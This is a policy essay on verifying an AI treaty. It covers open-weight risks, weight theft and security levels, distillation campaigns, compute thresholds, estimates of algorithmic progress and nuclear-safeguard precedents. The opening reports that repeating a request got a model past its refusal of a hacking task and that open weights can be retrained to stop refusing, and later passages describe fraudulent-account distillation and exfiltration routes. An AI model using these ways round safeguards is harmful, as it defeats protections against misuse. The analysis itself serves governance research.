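A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban accounts or withdraw the model, but AISI notes that it permanently loses these options once it releases the weights openly. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but repeating the request a few times got round the refusal.

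### Theft

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked too. Neither case tested a company's defences against a foreign intelligence service.

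To find out what such defences would take, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and in government. Its most urgent recommendations are to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, guard against disloyal employees, and use hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while the model runs. RAND expected that companies could take most of these steps within about a year.

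These steps would not stop the most capable governments. In 2024 RAND considered it impossible to protect a model connected to the internet from them, and suggested that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. RAND ranks security on five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against a state that has made the company a priority target. FAR.AI's talk *Security* estimates that most frontier companies are between the second and third levels, and perhaps starting some work on the fourth. The third is meant to withstand criminal syndicates and insiders. This is one speaker's guess, but if it is right, the parties to an AI treaty could probably steal each other's weights.

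### Imitation through a model's answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without taking its weights. The competitor sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

The best-documented recent cases come from the United States. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees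 had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

The US government has since made the same accusation. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop, and listed the American models each had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

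China rejects the accusations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China threatened countermeasures if Washington used them as a pretext for containing Chinese developers. Anthropic traced the accounts itself, using network addresses and other data that outsiders can't check, and it has long campaigned for the export controls that it says these cases justify. The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong, since several companies and agencies describe it, but it is much less certain how much of the Chinese models' ability came from that copying.

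Distillation is difficult for an inspector to notice because it takes so little compute. Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 30 billion weights per token on 16 million exchanges averaging 1,000 tokens each. At about 6 FLOP per weight per token, the training takes about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in 90 days. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, and this is true of the more ambitious kinds. DeepSeek, for example, used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, which needs far more computation than training on copied text. The developer must also start with a capable model of its own. Even so, an inspector looking for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would not notice the training on copied text.

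In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, has an index score of 147 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 and took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, just over 1 per cent as much. Distillation and better training methods may each explain part of the difference. A treaty that restricted runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have applied to Grok 4 but not to Kimi K2.5.

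Inspectors couldn't identify an imitation by comparing files either, because a distilled model has entirely different weights from the original. A stolen copy has the same weights until someone alters it. Evidence of distillation would have to come from the company whose model answered the questions, and even that company may not have seen those questions. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

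### What a treaty could still limit

Copying rules out verified disarmament, but it leaves four kinds of limit that an agreement could set:

| Limit | What inspectors would have to establish | Effect after one copy leaks |
|---|---|---|
| No training above a threshold | That no large run is under way | Still prevents stronger models, but not use of the leaked one |
| Security standards for weights | Where the declared copies are and how they could leave | Fails for that model, but still protects later ones |
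| A cap on large-scale inference | How many chips are running which models | Still limits mass use, but not a few copies on small clusters |
| No open release | Who published the weights | Fails if the leak is public, but not if the thief keeps the file |

Only the limit on training can keep the weights from existing, and it has to take effect early. Developers save the weights regularly during a run so that they can resume after a fault, and a model nearly nine-tenths trained is almost as capable as a finished one. If inspectors discovered the 90-day run on day 80, they would be too late to prevent much. Quarterly checks of the chip register could easily miss the period when stopping the run would still help, so monthly checks would be worth their extra cost.

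A leaked model also weakens the limit on training, because others can train it further and improve it with much less compute than a new model would need. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have not set up an independent way to check whether developers have used such fine-tuning, or distillation, to avoid a compute threshold.

Security standards have a nuclear parallel in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which obliges states to guard their plutonium and uranium. The IAEA advises on security when a state asks, but its safeguards inspections don't cover it. An AI treaty would have more reason to require security inspections, since one theft could put a model permanently out of control. But the most likely thief is the other party to the agreement, and a company would be reluctant to show that party's inspectors how it protects its weights.

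Inspectors could check only how fast data can leave the building, which would reveal less to them about the site. RAND suggests physical limits on the connections between the weights and the outside world. Text takes about four bytes per token, so the 16-chip system described above sends out roughly 3 kilobytes a second. If its only outgoing link carried 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than three years to extract one terabyte. A site with 100,000 such chips would produce about 20 megabytes of text a second, and a link fast enough to carry it could carry the weights out in 14 hours. At a large site, inspectors would therefore also have to confirm that the outgoing data was text. They would need guards at the doors too, because someone could carry the weights out on a drive.

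Keeping the weights inside a few buildings would make it easier to limit inference. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is critical to many possible agreements, but hard because inspectors have to know about all of the inference. They see promise in using strong security to keep the weights in one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors would also have to check that the model serving customers is the one a government has tested and approved. They could do this with the chips' signed certificates if they trusted the hardware.

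If a copy escaped, a cap on inference would still prevent its new owner from openly serving millions of people or filling a large data centre with agents. Stolen weights would be less valuable to a company because it could hardly sell access to them without attracting attention. The cap would do little to stop a criminal group from running the model on 16 chips. Scher and Thiergart also propose designing models to refuse to help anyone break international agreements, but anyone who has the weights could train that refusal away.

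A ban on open release would be the easiest of the four to monitor because any release is public. Other governments could download the model and test it within hours, though they could not undo the release. The ban would still face strong opposition. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face had recently used open models to investigate the attack on its own servers, after the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as hacking.

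A ban on publishing model weights would require China to give up more than the United States, since leading Chinese companies have built their international position on open models. Both sides would also have to agree on which models the ban covered. A compute threshold alone would be a poor test, because a model like Kimi K2.5 can match one trained with almost a hundred times as much compute. Finding a file online would not always identify the violator either. A government could post its own company's weights through an anonymous account and blame thieves, and weak security at AI companies would make the claim plausible.

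## Keeping a limit effective while the technology advances

Inspectors can detect a violation too late to undo it, because nobody can reliably recall a finished model. A limit can also fail while everyone obeys it, if developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. Nuclear inspectors have planned for late detection for decades. They have had less trouble with limits becoming outdated, because the amount of fissile material in a bomb has changed slowly. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy still bases its planning on about 4.

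### Detecting a violation before it pays off

The IAEA plans its inspections around the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else. The agency also sets timeliness goals, the longest delays it aims to allow between a diversion and its detection. The goals in this table come from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary:

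| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The agency may accept longer delays in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared material. For metal, the goal is already longer than the conversion time, so a state that diverted metal just after one inspection could finish the weapon's parts before the next. It would still have to assemble them.

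For AI, the closest equivalent of the conversion time is the length of the training run. In the earlier example, a run on 160,000 H100-class chips takes 90 days. Suppose inspectors check the register every month and have a 90 per cent chance of noticing the missing chips each time. If the run starts just after a check, they have a 90 per cent chance of catching it by day 30 and 99 per cent by day 60. If they checked quarterly, their next check would be on day 90, when the run is over.

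A run of this length therefore gives more warning than a diversion of plutonium if inspections are monthly. But a state with no fissile material to divert needs years to build a reactor or an enrichment plant, and other governments may notice the construction. A company whose chips already serve customers has nothing to build, and it can shorten the run by using more chips. With 480,000 chips, the run in the example takes 30 days, no longer than the interval between inspections.

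Detection also has to lead to a response. An exile group revealed Iran's plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006. A developer could complete fourteen 90-day training runs, one after another, in that time. In the agreement that Daley imagines in War on the Rocks, the parties settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. One consequence could be switching off a suspect cluster while inspectors investigate. An innocent owner would lose chip time but could resume training from its last saved weights.

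### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Daley treats algorithmic efficiency as a separate problem from hidden clusters, because efficiency gains let a developer train a more capable model without breaking the limit. Researchers measure these gains as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. They usually call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better training data.

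The most cited estimate is about 3-fold a year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using tests of how well a model predicts text. In simplified form, they fitted the equation

L = A × e^(−pt) / N^α + B × e^(−qt) / D^β,

where L is the prediction error, t is the time in years, and N and D are the numbers of weights and training tokens, as before. The constants p and q show how quickly better methods reduce the error for a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text. They imply that the compute needed for a given error halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

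A newer estimate is 6-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score for each model. They assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, which gave them three families of four Llama models each. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result depends heavily on the family. The first two Llama generations give about 5-fold and 4-fold, Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range is 1 to 50-fold.

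MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the three estimates. It groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their scores on an index of about ten tests and tracks the least compute that any developer had needed to reach each score. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of almost 60-fold, but the results for individual scores range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. As a check, the paper compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, did better with about a tenth of the training compute.

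In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that the result came from two unusually inefficient models. The author removed both and still got estimates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, but agreed that an estimate of 3-fold was too low.

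The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catch-up, or how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that some model already has. These developers can train on the leading model's answers, and they know the goal is achievable. The 6-fold estimate follows progress at the frontier and excludes models known to be distilled. The 3-fold estimate leaves out everything after pre-training.

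All the figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the lower two estimates, gives the published range as 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives some support to the low end. It finds that the cost of running models has fallen at close to the pre-training rate, after allowing for cheaper hardware.

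Negotiators would need the catch-up rate if they wanted to stop others from reproducing a dangerous ability that some model already has. The lower estimates would fit better if they wanted to stop everyone from going beyond today's frontier, because developers would have no stronger model to copy from.

### Fewer chips and shorter runs

The table shows how the example would change after two years at each rate. "The ability" means the ability that a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP produces today, and the register still lists 20 million chips.

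| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Checks per round for 90% detection | Time with 160,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160,000 | 290 | 90 days |
| 3-fold | 18,000 | 2,600 | 10 days |
| 6-fold | 4,400 | 10,000 | 2.5 days |
| 16-fold | 630 | 74,000 | 8 hours |
| 60-fold | 44 | 1 million | 36 minutes |

The last two rows are extreme, since nobody knows whether catch-up can continue at that speed for two years, but the rows above them are enough to cause problems for a limit.

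Inspectors could manage the extra checks. If the computing power needed for the training run fell 6-fold a year, monthly rounds would idle less than 0.2 per cent of the world's chips, assuming, as Baker does, that each check puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Hidden sites are a greater problem. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that detecting hidden capacity is the task most likely to fail as the threshold falls. After two years of 3-fold annual falls, the cluster needed for the run would draw about 21 megawatts. After two years of 6-fold falls, it would draw about 5, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of that size. Newer hardware also reduces the number of chips needed, because 4,600 of Nvidia's average chips of 2026 have as much computing power as 18,000 H100s.

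The last column shows that falling requirements also shorten the warning time. After two years of 3-fold progress, a violator that still had 160,000 chips could start and finish the run between two monthly inspections.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of two countries that pause frontier AI while their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret project would need to reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other country would have to respond. Deterring such a project then takes more monitoring. In Gan's numerical example, the pause remains worth its monitoring cost for 18.9 months. Safety research that both countries carry out and verify extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. These durations depend on the values Gan chose, but the model suggests that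 an agreement may need stronger monitoring each year just to stay as safe as it was.

### Reinforcement learning and heavier use of inference

Compute thresholds date from when developers improved models mainly through larger pre-training runs. Since late 2024, developers have relied more on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering. On Ho and colleagues' combined score, every model that set a new record between October 2024 and their study a year later was a reasoning model.

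Teaching a model to reason can take very little compute compared with pre-training, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). Reinforcement learning also requires fewer exchanges of weight updates between chips, so it is easier to spread over several sites. Some developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, though a threshold may not count all of it. Ansari notes that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, so a developer could add abilities to a permitted model without coming near the threshold again.

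Using more compute for inference can improve a model's results without further training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on some software in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 per cent. The 50 attempts use 50 times as much inference compute as one, but the model's training compute is unchanged. Extra inference helps most on tasks where a computer can recognise a correct answer.

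*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons longer and makes repeated attempts. All the threshold rules the paper reviews count training compute, and none imposes obligations based on inference.

The substitution has limits. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model at the level of GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference, though developers are quickly increasing how much models can use. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) adds that a company would find it expensive to run extra inference for every customer. Expense is less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs only a few successes. MIRI's essay cites research in which a model produced working exploits for about $24 each.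 But a dangerous use that needed a great deal of inference would require a large cluster, which inspectors might already be monitoring.

### Whether the best models still need the most compute

Supporters of thresholds can reply that developers still use the most compute for the leading models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period the paper covers. Improvements in methods that all developers shared made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

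The same study also has evidence against relying on compute. Because some developers have better private methods, the compute needed to reach a given ability differs by up to 61-fold. A threshold that stops one company might therefore leave another free to build an equally capable model. Kimi K2.5, for example, matched Grok 4 with about 1 per cent of its estimated compute. Epoch AI also observes that models improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute.

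These findings are compatible. Extra compute has kept a few developers ahead, while better methods have let others reach the same abilities later at much lower cost. A threshold is therefore better at slowing the leading developers than at stopping others from reaching abilities that already exist.

Ho and colleagues' figures suggest that a cap on training compute would roughly halve the pace of progress at the frontier. Frontier capability has risen by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At that rate, the best permitted model would still improve over two years by about as much as GPT-5 did on GPT-4.5.

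Progress under a cap might be slower than that, because researchers need compute to test new methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes this point, and the literature review in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Some methods also help more in larger runs. Epoch AI describes one experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

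*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which better methods help only as long as developers have enough training compute to use them. In this case, capability would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. But the paper points out that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

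### Centrifuges and the speed of treaties

New technology has also made nuclear verification harder. Most of the large enrichment plants built in the 1940s and 1950s used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Diffusion uses roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit, at least twelve times as much as centrifuges, and requires enormous plants. The American plant at Oak Ridge, completed in 1945, was a U-shaped building with sides about 800 metres long. Centrifuges let a state enrich uranium in an ordinary-looking hall. They also made it quicker to switch from making reactor fuel to making bomb material, because a diffusion plant contains so much gas that its output takes months to change.

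Centrifuges made secret enrichment easier, but inspectors had time to adapt. The Soviet Union was using centrifuges on an industrial scale by the 1960s, and Western European companies followed in the 1970s. The owners of the technology agreed on inspections inside centrifuge halls in 1983, and the IAEA began routinely swabbing for uranium particles in the 1990s. Throughout this period, the amount of highly enriched uranium a state needed for a bomb stayed the same. Algorithmic progress likewise makes cheating easier to hide, but it also reduces the compute a violator needs.

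Treaties usually take so long to agree that AI would advance substantially in the meantime. Six years passed between the exposure of Iraq's programme and the Additional Protocol. New START took only 21 months, from the start of talks in May 2009 to its entry into force in February 2011, partly because American and Russian negotiators could build on an earlier treaty. In 21 months, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall about 7-fold by the lowest of the three estimates and more than 20-fold by the middle one. A compute limit agreed on the first day of talks would therefore be badly out of date before inspections began.

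Governments can amend the technical parts of a treaty faster than they can negotiate a new one, but amending can still be slow. In November 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. The change took effect the following June, more than two years after attackers used a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury.

### Ways to keep the threshold current

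The simplest remedy is to write a falling threshold into the agreement. If T₀ is the starting threshold and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the threshold after t years is

T = T₀ / g^t.

If the threshold started at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and g were 3, it would fall to 5.6 × 10^25 after two years. But negotiators would have to choose g in advance. If they chose 3 and the true rate were 6, the threshold would be four times too high by then. If they chose 6 and the true rate were 3, it would be four times too low and would ban some runs unnecessarily.

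They could allow for this by setting the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. A 100-fold margin would last about four years if progress were 3-fold a year, two and a half at 6-fold and just over one at 60-fold. It would also immediately subject many more companies to the limit. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that inspectors must either monitor a growing share of the world's compute or monitor a large share from the start.

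Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that each cut in the threshold may also require inspectors to monitor smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, controlling compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants governments to act before that happens.

A technical body could adjust the threshold as evidence came in. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a useful precedent. Its members take advice from expert panels and can vote to phase out a controlled chemical faster, and the decision binds all of them without a new round of ratification. In 1992 they moved the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. An AI body would have a harder job, because companies keep some of their best methods secret and the experts might not know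 how efficient those methods are. In an agreement between only the United States and China, a vote could not settle a disagreement. A deadlock would then leave the threshold fixed as the technology advanced, unless the agreement lowered it automatically until both governments agreed to stop.

Several papers suggest ways that thresholds could also account for inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* proposes keeping 10^26 FLOP for most models and setting a lower limit, such as 10^24, for those trained to benefit from long reasoning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* would count unusually heavy inference as additional training compute, treating a 1,000-fold excess as roughly a 100-fold increase in training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers counting all the compute used to develop and run a model, with cloud companies keeping the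 tally. It warns that this would be more intrusive, because the monitors would have to learn something about what customers were doing. The lower limit for reasoning models would be easier to inspect, since it depends on how the developer trained the model and not on how customers later use it.

Capability tests would measure the danger more directly. But a developer can't test a model until it has trained at least part of it, and by then someone could copy the weights. The results also depend on how much inference the testers allow. Tests may be more useful for deciding when to revise a threshold. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the simulations with no acceleration, whereas the IAEA usually designs its material accounts to keep false alarms at 5 per cent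 or less. An alarm from this method could justify a review, but it would be a poor reason to cut the threshold automatically.

Finally, governments could restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Barnett thinks some such restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. This is conceivable because relatively few people can advance the state of the art. But researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and a state might refuse to open its classified programmes to inspectors even if it had nothing to hide.

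The Additional Protocol requires states to declare their research on enrichment. A secret discovery does little for a state until it builds machines and obtains uranium, and inspectors can look for both. An AI developer could use a secret training method immediately, on chips that inspectors had already counted and approved. If AI systems came to do most of the research, interviews with people would reveal much less, and inspectors would have to monitor what those systems were working on.
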